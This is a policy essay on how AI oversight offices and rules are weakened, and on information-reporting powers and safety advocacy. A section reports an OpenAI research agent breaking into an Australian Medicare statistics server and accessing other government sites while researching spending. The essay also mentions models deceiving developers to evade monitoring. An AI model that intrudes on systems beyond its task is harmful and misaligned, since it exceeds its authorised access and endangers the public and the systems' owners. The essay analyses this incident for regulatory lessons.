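The best example of delay comes from the European Union. The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the change entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

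The EU had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The delay was therefore partly a failure of capacity. The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, and a rule already in force is harder to postpone than one that has not yet taken effect.

Supporters of rules fared worse in Colorado. The state passed its AI Act in 2024 with a start date of February 2026. Legislators postponed the start to the end of June, then in May replaced the law with the weaker version that followed xAI's lawsuit, so the original never applied to anyone. A long preparation period makes a law easier to pass, but it also gives opponents time to get rid of it. The conditional rules that Winter and Bullock favor could give opponents even more time, since the trigger may be years away.

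Refusing to enforce a law is quicker than changing it. In 2024 Congress passed a law, with large majorities from both parties, that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump took office three days later and told the Justice Department not to enforce it, then extended that instruction several times, for about a year in all. The app stayed available for almost the whole period, despite the law's heavy fines and clear deadline.

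Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*, judges have generally declined to review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. Non-enforcement can therefore be as hard to challenge in court as hollowing out an agency, which qualifies Freeman and Jacobs's contrast.

Even so, an unenforced rule can still influence companies. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their US app stores when the ban took effect and restored it weeks later, after the attorney general assured them that they would not be punished. They had reason to worry, since the government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty and a later administration might decide to seek one. An AI developer that ignores an unenforced safety duty takes a similar risk. But a company can't be penalized later for tests that a neglected testing office never ran.

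A legislature can also remove a rule outright, or another government can displace it. Federal preemption is especially powerful because one law can affect many states at once. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the proposed three-year freeze would cover, among other things, a California law that makes developers summarize their training data and part of the state's law on labelling AI-generated content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. But preemption needs an act of Congress, and none of the bills in the package had reached the House floor by mid-September.

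Finally, a rule can become outdated even if no one changes it, as SB 1047's cost threshold would have. An office is more durable than a rule mainly because it can update its tests as models change without asking a legislature, as long as it keeps its staff.

### Offices and rules compared

The table separates the methods, because the differences among them are larger than the difference between offices and rules as a whole.

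| Method | Who can do it | How visible it is | How easily it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an office's director, or leave the post empty | The president or a department head | High at first, then easy to forget | Easily, once someone qualified accepts |
| Stop an office from publishing | The president or a department head | Low, since outsiders have to notice missing reports | Easily, though old findings may be out of date |
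| End an office's funding | Congress | Fairly high, though a small sum can escape notice | Slowly, because the staff will have left |
| Delay a rule | The legislature, or an agency if the law allows | High | With difficulty, usually by another law |
| Decline to enforce a rule | The president, an agency or a prosecutor | High if announced, low if not | Easily, and possibly with penalties for past breaches |
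| Repeal or preempt a rule | The legislature, or Congress for state laws | High | With great difficulty, by another law |

Advocates should expect offices to be weakened more often than rules, but damage to a rule to last longer. The executive can do most of the damage to an office without the legislature, and a friendlier successor can repair much of it. Delaying or repealing a law usually takes a vote of the legislature, which the next president can't reverse alone.

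Quiet interference is the greater worry for someone who expects a crisis before January 2029, because the present administration could still be in charge, while repeal matters more over a longer period. Non-enforcement is a serious risk to federal rules in either case, so a rule that only the president's appointees can enforce has a smaller advantage over an office than its supporters may expect.

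### How long offices and programmes last

Political scientists once thought that government agencies almost never die. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that 148 (about 85%) of the 175 organisations in a group of federal departments in 1923 still existed in 1973.

His method made agencies look more durable than they were. An agency that Congress created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 appears in neither of the two years he compared. In 2002 David Lewis avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation. He found that 62% of the more than 400 US agencies in his data, all created between 1946 and 1997, had ended. He attributed much of the risk to politics, since an agency was more likely to end when its opponents came to power.

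Lewis's figure is compatible with a fairly low risk of closure in any one year. An agency with a 3% chance of ending each year has just under a 50% chance of lasting 23 years. The yearly risk is the one that matters to an advocate who expects dangerous AI soon.

Lewis later found that agencies insulated from presidential control tended to last longer. Much of his evidence comes from when Congress could protect commissioners from being fired. *Slaughter* has removed this protection from agencies like the FTC, so new commissions may not last as long as his results suggest.

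Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. They reported in 2010 that a programme's size and survival depended strongly on how the parties' strength in Congress had changed since it passed. Programmes were more likely to be cut or ended when the coalition that created them had lost seats.

This is mildly encouraging for CAISI. Its supporters come from both parties, so a change of majority should threaten it less than it would an office that only one party wanted. H.R. 9363 could pass under a Republican House in December or a Democratic one later, and in either case members who voted for it would probably remain in Congress.

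These studies can't settle whether offices outlast rules, because none of them tracked a comparable group of legal duties. They also measure survival rather than performance, so a center with no permanent director and no published reports still counts as surviving. The evidence does show that founding an office doesn't make it safe. But CAISI's experience suggests that advocates should worry at least as much about an office surviving and doing little as about it being abolished.

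### Which safeguards would help

Writing CAISI into law would protect it from the simplest threat, a Commerce secretary closing it by order. The June draft of H.R. 9363 would also require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Those provisions might have given CAISI a place in the discussions about Mythos and Fable, though a president could still ignore the director's advice.

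The draft would also require the Commerce secretary to report to Congress each year on the center's budget and staff shortages. This is a useful check, because committees would see staff numbers falling before the center had lost most of its experts. But a secretary who had caused the shortage would have little reason to describe it fully.

The draft's protection would also be temporary, because under its five-year sunset clause a law signed in December 2026 would lapse in December 2031. The administration then in office could keep the center going without a statute, as governments have since 2023. But members who wanted the center gone could let the law lapse instead of having to pass a repeal, and supporters would then have to pass a renewal to restore its protection. The House Science Committee approved an amended text, so advocates should check the sunset clause in whatever version reaches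 the floor.

Removal protection now offers much less. Congress might still limit the Commerce secretary's power to fire a CAISI director, since the Court has twice allowed restrictions on removing certain inferior officers. But Congressional Research Service analysts think *Slaughter* may have put those decisions in doubt. Congress could instead require Senate confirmation, which would give senators a say over who gets the job and bring the post under the law that limits how long an acting official can serve. But a slow or hostile Senate could leave the office without a director for months, a problem CAISI already has.

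Funding that doesn't depend on yearly spending bills would help against a hostile Congress. Without it, Congress could defund even a codified CAISI, as it did the Office of Technology Assessment. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator created after the 2008 financial crisis, shows the limits of such funding. The bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, and this arrangement protected it for about fourteen years. Then, in February 2025, an acting director appointed by the president told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the time being, and he ordered staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

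The bureau is also an exception to the general rule that courts stay out. In 2025 a federal judge blocked the dismissal of most of its staff. An appeals panel ruled for the administration that August, and the full appeals court later agreed to rehear the case. Lawsuits can slow the weakening of an office that has a detailed statute, but plaintiffs trying to protect CAISI would have much less law to rely on.

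Fees from developers could also give CAISI a steadier income, as the draft Great American AI Act proposed, but they work better if testing is compulsory. If testing is voluntary, a company unhappy with its results can stop paying as well as stop cooperating, and the center would have a financial reason to please its largest customers.

A deadline that a court can enforce is more promising, if the law describes the task precisely. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges order an agency to do something it has unlawfully failed to do, but in 2004 the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the law requires. A judge could order the center to issue a particular report required by law, but could hardly enforce a general duty to test well.

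The June draft has several deadlines of the right kind. The Commerce secretary would have to set up the center within 60 days and appoint a director within three months, and the center would have 180 days to define which AI systems it covers. But the first two deadlines apply only once. If the first director resigned after three months, as Fall did, the bill would set no deadline for choosing another. A simple fix would be a clause requiring a new director within 90 days of any vacancy.

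Somebody also has to be able to sue. Plaintiffs in federal court normally have to show that the failure harmed them, which is difficult when an office has only become less useful. The Clean Air Act partly deals with this by letting citizens sue the Environmental Protection Agency when it misses a mandatory duty. A similar clause for CAISI would make its deadlines more credible, though plaintiffs would still have to show that they were harmed.

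The most valuable change to H.R. 9363 would probably be a duty to publish evaluations. Under the June draft the director "may" release them, so an administration could stop publication again without breaking the law. Making every result public would go too far, because companies take part voluntarily and some would withdraw. Detailed findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons could also help attackers.

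A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The bill could require that every three months the center publish a list of the models it had tested, with the dates and whether it had found a serious risk. The center could send the details to the relevant committees in confidence. The draft bars publication of a developer's information without its consent, so the bill would need an exception for the list. Companies might object, but the exception would burden them much less than mandatory testing. If the center didn't publish the list, journalists and legislators would know within weeks that something was wrong, and a judge could order the release of a specific document.

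## Powers to demand information from AI developers

A public list of tests would show what CAISI had done with the models that companies chose to share with it. It wouldn't help officials learn about a model or an accident that a company preferred to keep quiet. To learn about those, they need the power to demand information.

Under the two tests for sorting measures, a power to demand information is part capacity and part binding rule. If the office's budget fell to zero, developers would still owe their reports, though nobody would read them. If the legislature repealed the duty to report, the office would keep its staff and old files but get no new information. An advocate who wins this power therefore gets some of both from one campaign. How much of each depends on who receives the information, what they can do with it and how much the requirement burdens the company.

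### Five ways to get information

| Method | Who receives the information | Who can act on it | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirement | The public | Critics, customers and legislators, plus prosecutors if the law bans false statements | Possible loss of trade secrets |
| Reporting requirement | A government office | That office, within its legal powers | Staff time and the risk of a leak |
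| Incident reporting | A government office, and sometimes the victim | Whoever can repair the damage or warn others | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits |
| Whistleblower protection | The official or manager an employee goes to | That official, or the company itself | Almost nothing, unless it retaliates |
| Audit | An outside auditor | The company, or a regulator that sees the results | Fees, and opening its records and models to outsiders |

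Winter and Bullock want governments to combine publication with confidential reporting. Publication lets academics and independent researchers check a company's claims at no cost to the taxpayer, but a company can't publish everything without helping its competitors. Confidential reports can go into more detail. Once both are in place, Winter and Bullock would add audits, so that an outsider can judge whether a company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. They accept that audits are more of a burden, although some leading AI companies have asked for them.

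Whistleblower protection is the only one of these methods in which the company doesn't choose what to reveal. Its value depends on which employees the law protects and where they can take their concerns. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who notice a danger have to rely on the state's general law, which covers reports of lawbreaking, and releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect any disclosure to a suitable federal agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. American railway workers already have a similar right to report hazards.

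### The reporting rule of 2024

The United States has already tried to use an existing law to make frontier developers report to the government. President Biden's October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to collect the information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president prepare industry for national defence. The act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

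The job went to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it thought were developing the most powerful models, or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) set out in these steps:

1. Every three months, a company would email the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or planned to within six months. The same applied to a company acquiring a very large computing cluster.
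2. The bureau would send questions about the company's training plans, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its safety tests. The tests included attempts to get a model to help with biological weapons or copy itself.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer.
4. It would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, or seven to clarify an answer that raised further questions.

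After its first report, a company with nothing new to report would have had to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau promised to keep the answers confidential.

Very few companies would have had to do this. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 were over the thresholds, because nearly every model then in use had taken less computing power to train. It put the total work for all of them at 5,000 hours a year. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as one email every few months from about five companies, which leaves out the follow-up questions. Split among five companies, BIS's total is 1,000 hours each, or about half of one employee's working year. That is still very little for a company that can afford such a large training run.

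According to Winter and Bullock, the companies didn't object to the basic idea when the bureau asked for comments. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the government had to keep the information secure.

Some conservatives objected to the legal basis. The bureau had argued that arms manufacturers would soon depend on advanced AI, so the government needed to know whether the models were available, reliable and safe from theft. It also wanted to know what an enemy could do with them. This is a reasonable case for asking about security and reliability, but critics could fairly ask whether Congress had meant a defence production law to support general monitoring of AI safety.

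No court had to decide, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the government later abandoned the proposal. The revocation left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so a later president could try the same approach.

This history shows the appeal and the risk of using executive authority. Less than three months after Biden signed the order, the bureau was already sending out its survey, without needing a vote in Congress. But the permanent rule was still only a proposal when Biden left office, almost fifteen months after signing the order. Even a finished rule would have been vulnerable, though the next administration would normally have needed another rulemaking to withdraw it.

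The measure probably lapsed more because of its legal basis than because of companies' attitudes, since they had accepted the principle and the burden on them would have been small. Advocates who want the government to keep receiving information after a change of president need a statute. The companies might not resist one much if it placed the same duty on the same few of them.

### What the newer laws require

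States and the European Union have since adopted duties of their own.

| Measure | What a developer provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The public receives the framework and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services receives the rest |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports | The public receives the framework; the state receives the incident reports |
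| Illinois's SB 315 | Access for an outside audit | An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays |
| EU Code of Practice | A detailed safety framework and a report on how each model complies with it | The EU AI Office, in some cases |

The EU Code implements the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and calls for much more detail than the American state laws. Winter and Bullock think this difference is appropriate because most of the information the states require is made public. They also doubt that state governments can store and use more sensitive reports, so they would leave those to the federal government.

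The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

This matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public hears about it. But the duty covers only a summary, and the act doesn't require the office to employ anyone who can judge it. It also doesn't let the office question the developer, inspect a model or order a fix. The office can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, so a report could in principle reach the experts at CAISI.

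Only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer can face a penalty for failing to report an incident, publishing a false statement or breaking its own framework. The law sets no penalty for the incident itself.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering one, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It has to be one of the following:

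- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

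Most of these apply only after somebody has been hurt. Only the last would reliably produce a warning before any harm, and only if the developer recognises the deception. The narrow wording spares companies from reporting every malfunction, which probably made the law easier to pass, but the state may hear little about near misses.

A federal law could require developers to disclose more. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would require them to report failures of critical safeguards and any loss of control over autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk. They would also have to give testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents. That would add the power to ask follow-up questions, which California's office lacks.

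So far there is little public evidence that any office has used the information it receives. California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed the deadline but no report. At the federal level, BIS received answers to its 2024 survey and drew on the same list of topics for its proposed rule, but it published no survey findings with the proposal. Advocates can therefore show that governments can collect this information, but they can't yet point to a decision that improved because of it.

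### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

The best recent example of a government receiving such information is from Australia, where OpenAI had no AI-specific duty to report. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

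OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it made the Medicare statistics server follow its instructions. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

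OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of old agent runs that it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It emailed an address that takes security tips from the public.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

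### What a deadline would have changed

A reporting deadline would have applied even though OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first. The table is based on the assumptions that a law covered the incident and that the time limit started on 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the breach.

| Time allowed after discovery | Report due by | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
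| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours, as in New York | 15 August | 26 |
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 14 |

The extra weeks would have been useful. Services Australia took the website offline on 15 September, about five and a half days after OpenAI's email arrived. If it had acted as quickly on a report on 15 August, the site would have gone offline around 20 August. While the site was online, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

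A company can meet a reporting deadline without guessing. SB 53 lets developers correct a report after filing it, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information.

But no deadline would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and 12 August, because reporting duties of this kind begin when the company discovers an incident. A company that never checks its old runs has nothing to report. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its wider review of possible incidents, so a less careful company would have a financial reason to skip such a review.

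Better monitoring let OpenAI discover breaches faster. Kwon said the company now monitors training runs in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. This let it warn New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A legal duty to monitor agents would shorten the delay before discovery more than a stricter deadline would, but it would be a safety duty rather than an information power.

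How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. Under California's definition, OpenAI probably would have had nothing to report, since nobody was hurt and there is no public sign that the agent deceived the company. LawAI's analysts reached a similar view of how the state laws apply to the Hugging Face attack.

Whistleblower protection would have been little help. SB 53 protects eligible staff who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, so an employee who wanted to warn Australia in August could not have relied on it.

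### What a qualified office would have added

The Australian government also had delays, though shorter ones than OpenAI's. Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia found the email in a daily sweep the afternoon after it arrived, almost 36 hours after OpenAI had sent it, and began checking the claim after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, marked the incident as low impact and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency.

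The staff verified the report, looked for further damage and took the site down, which were reasonable steps for dealing with a faulty website. But they treated the incident mainly as a security flaw in their server. A briefing for the minister on 18 September called it low impact and found no regulatory implications.

Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier in the year, heard about the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon, someone in the minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the institute. He replied that he had not, because his team had been working on the technical response.

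If the email had gone straight to the institute, its staff could have asked why OpenAI had let an agent without normal safeguards onto the open internet, and whether the agent had visited other government sites. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had gained access to data on at least five federal and state sites. A specialist office could also have recognised the connection with Hugging Face at once. It is harder to know whether the institute had enough staff to do this well.

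An earlier deadline would therefore have led to the Medicare site being fixed sooner, but if the report had still gone to the same public inbox, the government would not have understood the danger much better. Naming the office that must receive the report is an easy improvement that would also help the company. According to Kwon, OpenAI's staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and written to their technical counterparts. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the choice of inbox as well as the delay.

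Australia has since promised changes to both the duty and the office. On 10 November Albanese's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, but did not publish the review. One recommendation is to consider making it compulsory to report, within a set time, incidents that include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That wording would cover an agent that broke into a website without hurting anyone.

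Another recommendation is to explore protecting developers who report quickly, as Australia already limits the use of some information that companies share with it. Companies may report sooner if their reports can't be used as evidence against them. But protection that is too broad would let a careless developer escape responsibility by confessing. The limits on regulators' use of company information in the June draft of H.R. 9363 go further in that direction. A narrower rule could keep the report itself from being used as evidence while leaving regulators free to gather the same facts independently.

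*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government also plans a regulator that could impose large penalties, while the AI Safety Institute would assess models independently. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the staff would come from and how anyone would know they were capable. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the answer may depend on next year's budget as well as the law.

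### Whether disclosure takes the place of safety duties

Some supporters of binding rules fear that weak measures crowd out strong ones. They have more reason to be wary of information powers than of a testing office, because a transparency law looks more like regulation.

SB 53 may even reward thin documents like the one xAI published. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less runs less risk of a penalty. The act requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities and secures its models, but lets the company choose how strict to be on each. A determined attorney general could challenge a framework that skipped a subject, but would have a harder time challenging one that covered it badly.

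Winter and Bullock reply that better-informed officials will write better rules. This is a good reason to collect information before writing detailed rules, but it doesn't show that the detailed rules will follow, which is the point in dispute.

Australia offers some evidence that disclosures can create demand for safety duties. Two months after OpenAI's email, the government had announced a new regulator and was considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. It was also considering six obligations on developers, which went beyond incident reporting to include security controls and independent evaluation. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the government might have had nothing to respond to.

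The evidence is limited because the government was already preparing national AI standards and much of the anger was about Medicare and the long delay. The safety duties are still proposals, and Parliament could pass the reporting requirement and drop the rest. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting, so that requirement should face the least opposition. Advocates will learn more from what happens to the other five obligations.

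The effect also depends on whether anyone outside the receiving office sees what companies report. Australians reacted to a named company and a famous public service. California's yearly summary will combine incidents and omit company names, which protects companies that report honestly but gives voters and legislators much less to react to. The state can send individual reports to the legislature but doesn't have to.

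Advocates could reduce the risk of displacement by connecting the information to a later decision. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. Another clause could require the department to say whether the incidents reported that year justify new safety duties, and to publish its reasons. Legislators could still ignore the advice, but they would have to do so publicly and with the evidence available to them.

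## What AI safety groups have asked for since 2023

Most groups that campaign on AI safety have asked for a government office, a reporting requirement and a safety rule, all within a year or two. AI companies usually joined them in asking for the office but objected to the rule. Signing a letter takes almost no effort, so what a group drafted, paid for or turned down is better evidence of what it wanted most.

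### Three letters signed with industry

In April 2024 more than 80 organisations asked Congress to give NIST the full $48 million it had requested for its AI work in fiscal 2025 (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The Federation organised the request with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for safeguards on AI; the Center for AI Safety; Public Knowledge, a consumer group; and BSA, a trade association for software companies.

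Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir signed the request to fund a measurement agency. So did the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has since called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The signers disagreed about much else in AI policy. But the AI Safety Institute, which was only one part of the request, received $10 million in fiscal 2025, the same as the year before.

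ARI organised two more letters that year with the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies. Both asked Congress to write the institute into law. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the July letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees. In October more than 60 organisations wrote to the party leaders in both chambers.

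Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called authorizing the AI Safety Institute "an easy, bipartisan step" and the most important AI measure Congress could still pass that year, according to the group's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Two committees approved bills, but both expired without a floor vote.

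The organisers' public arguments had little to do with catastrophe. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) presented the institute as a place where experts could develop voluntary standards and so help with "de-risking adoption of AI technologies". In a July statement, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) pointed out that NIST has no regulatory authority and has long worked well with business. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, argued that the institute would help stop other countries from setting global AI standards.

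Companies could sign letters like these and still oppose binding rules. OpenAI signed in April and July, then opposed California's SB 1047 in August, arguing that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Meta also signed in July and opposed SB 1047. The letters are therefore good evidence that industry accepted an office with no authority over companies, but weak evidence of what the safety groups preferred, since several of those groups were working on binding rules in the same months.

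### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy published its own bill two weeks before the NIST letter it signed. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) lists the bill's main parts as permits for developing advanced AI, monitoring of hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The bill had no sponsor in Congress when it was released, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

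In April 2025 the group rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on a government agency. Green-Lowe, in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, explained how the new version would work:

1. A company that wanted to deploy one of the most advanced models would have to get a private audit.
2. A small government office, with special powers to recruit technical staff, would check whether the audit was accurate and complete.
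3. If the audit didn't satisfy the office, it could block the model's deployment.

Some companies voluntarily hire outside evaluators. Green-Lowe argued that these evaluators have little bargaining power, because a company that dislikes their questions can stop using them. Many see only an early version of the model and have to rush. A legal requirement, with an office able to stop a model's release, would let them be candid.

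The bill would also have made companies that jointly caused a catastrophe each liable for all of it, so a developer could not have escaped liability by shifting the risk to a partner that had no money. Wholesalers selling at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have had to report the sales, and the office would have needed analysts to interpret the reports. The bill therefore combined a binding rule with a power to collect information and a request for staff.

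The Center for AI Policy also made smaller requests. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* contained three short proposals, on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. In September 2024 the group urged House leaders to bring the Science Committee's AI bills to the floor. In October it supported the Commerce Department's reporting rule and asked Congress to authorize it explicitly. That was good advice, since the rule did not survive the change of president.

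By its own count, the group held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. It averaged about six full-time employees and never had more than ten.

Three offices accepted the group's edits to their bills. Some edits concerned capacity, such as giving a safety office more powers or keeping its officials financially independent. None of the bills became law, and Green-Lowe would not name the offices, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. In 2025 he wrote that the group would have to shut down within 30 days unless it found new donors. It didn't find enough and closed. This doesn't show that donors disliked binding rules, because they may have had doubts about the organisation itself.

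### State bills and their sponsors

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and lobby for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm), and Economic Security Project Action, which mainly works on economic policy.

They also wanted government capacity. SB 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, would have created a publicly owned computing cluster and a state division to certify certain models before companies could train them, according to *New state agency would be required to certify AI models* by Chamber of Progress. The trade group opposed the certification plan, arguing that it would entrench the largest companies. The Action Fund and Encode Justice signed the July letter for the federal institute while the bill was before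 the California Assembly.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters asked for less. In 2025, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security Action California sponsored SB 53 with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Experts convened by Newsom had recommended more transparency from developers earlier that year. SB 53 followed much of their advice by replacing SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care with duties to publish and report. It kept the plan for a public computing cluster. Newsom signed the bill that September.

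This is the clearest case of advocates changing their request after a defeat. They still asked for a binding law, but one that mostly produced information.

New York's RAISE Act had similar support, and Encode campaigned for it. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the version on Governor Hochul's desk would have let state officials see a developer's unredacted safety protocols on request. Advocates had therefore asked for access to information as well as a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Hochul's negotiations removed the ban, as the comparison with SB 1047 showed.

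### Campaigns for a pause or a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it. The laboratories didn't pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

The letter's signatories also asked for more government capacity, including new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing clusters, a system of audits and public money for safety research. Most of the news coverage was about the pause.

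PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, holds protests and calls for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can make them safe. ControlAI, Miotti's British group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, a plan to prohibit the development of superintelligence for 20 years and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators would be able to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. A state would need many skilled inspectors to do this, so groups that campaign for the strictest rules are, in effect, also campaigning for a very large regulator.

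Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI signed the April or July letters on NIST. That is weak evidence of specialisation, because both began in Europe and had less reason to care about an American agency's budget.

In 2023 the most powerful companies were also asking for strong rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models that year. By 2025 the federal government was trying to stop states from passing even milder laws. ControlAI turned to individual legislators, and by the end of that year more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a six-month pause, called in October 2025 for an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until there was broad scientific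 agreement that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support.

### How the moratorium fight changed the agenda

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans were using a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority, without a filibuster, but covers only budget measures, so Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

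ARI, Encode and other groups campaigned against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, as did state legislators and attorneys general from both parties. They needed Republican votes, since Democrats and their allies held only 47 Senate seats. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the provision. On 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1.

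The vote probably overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, since few had a reason to join the losing side once the compromise had collapsed. But the victory mattered a great deal to the groups behind state bills. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. The House version of the moratorium would have made both laws unenforceable.

It didn't end the campaign for preemption, and safety groups have had to respond to a new attempt every few months:

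- In late 2025 supporters of preemption tried and failed to add it to the yearly defense bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds.
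- In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for Congress to pass.
- On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

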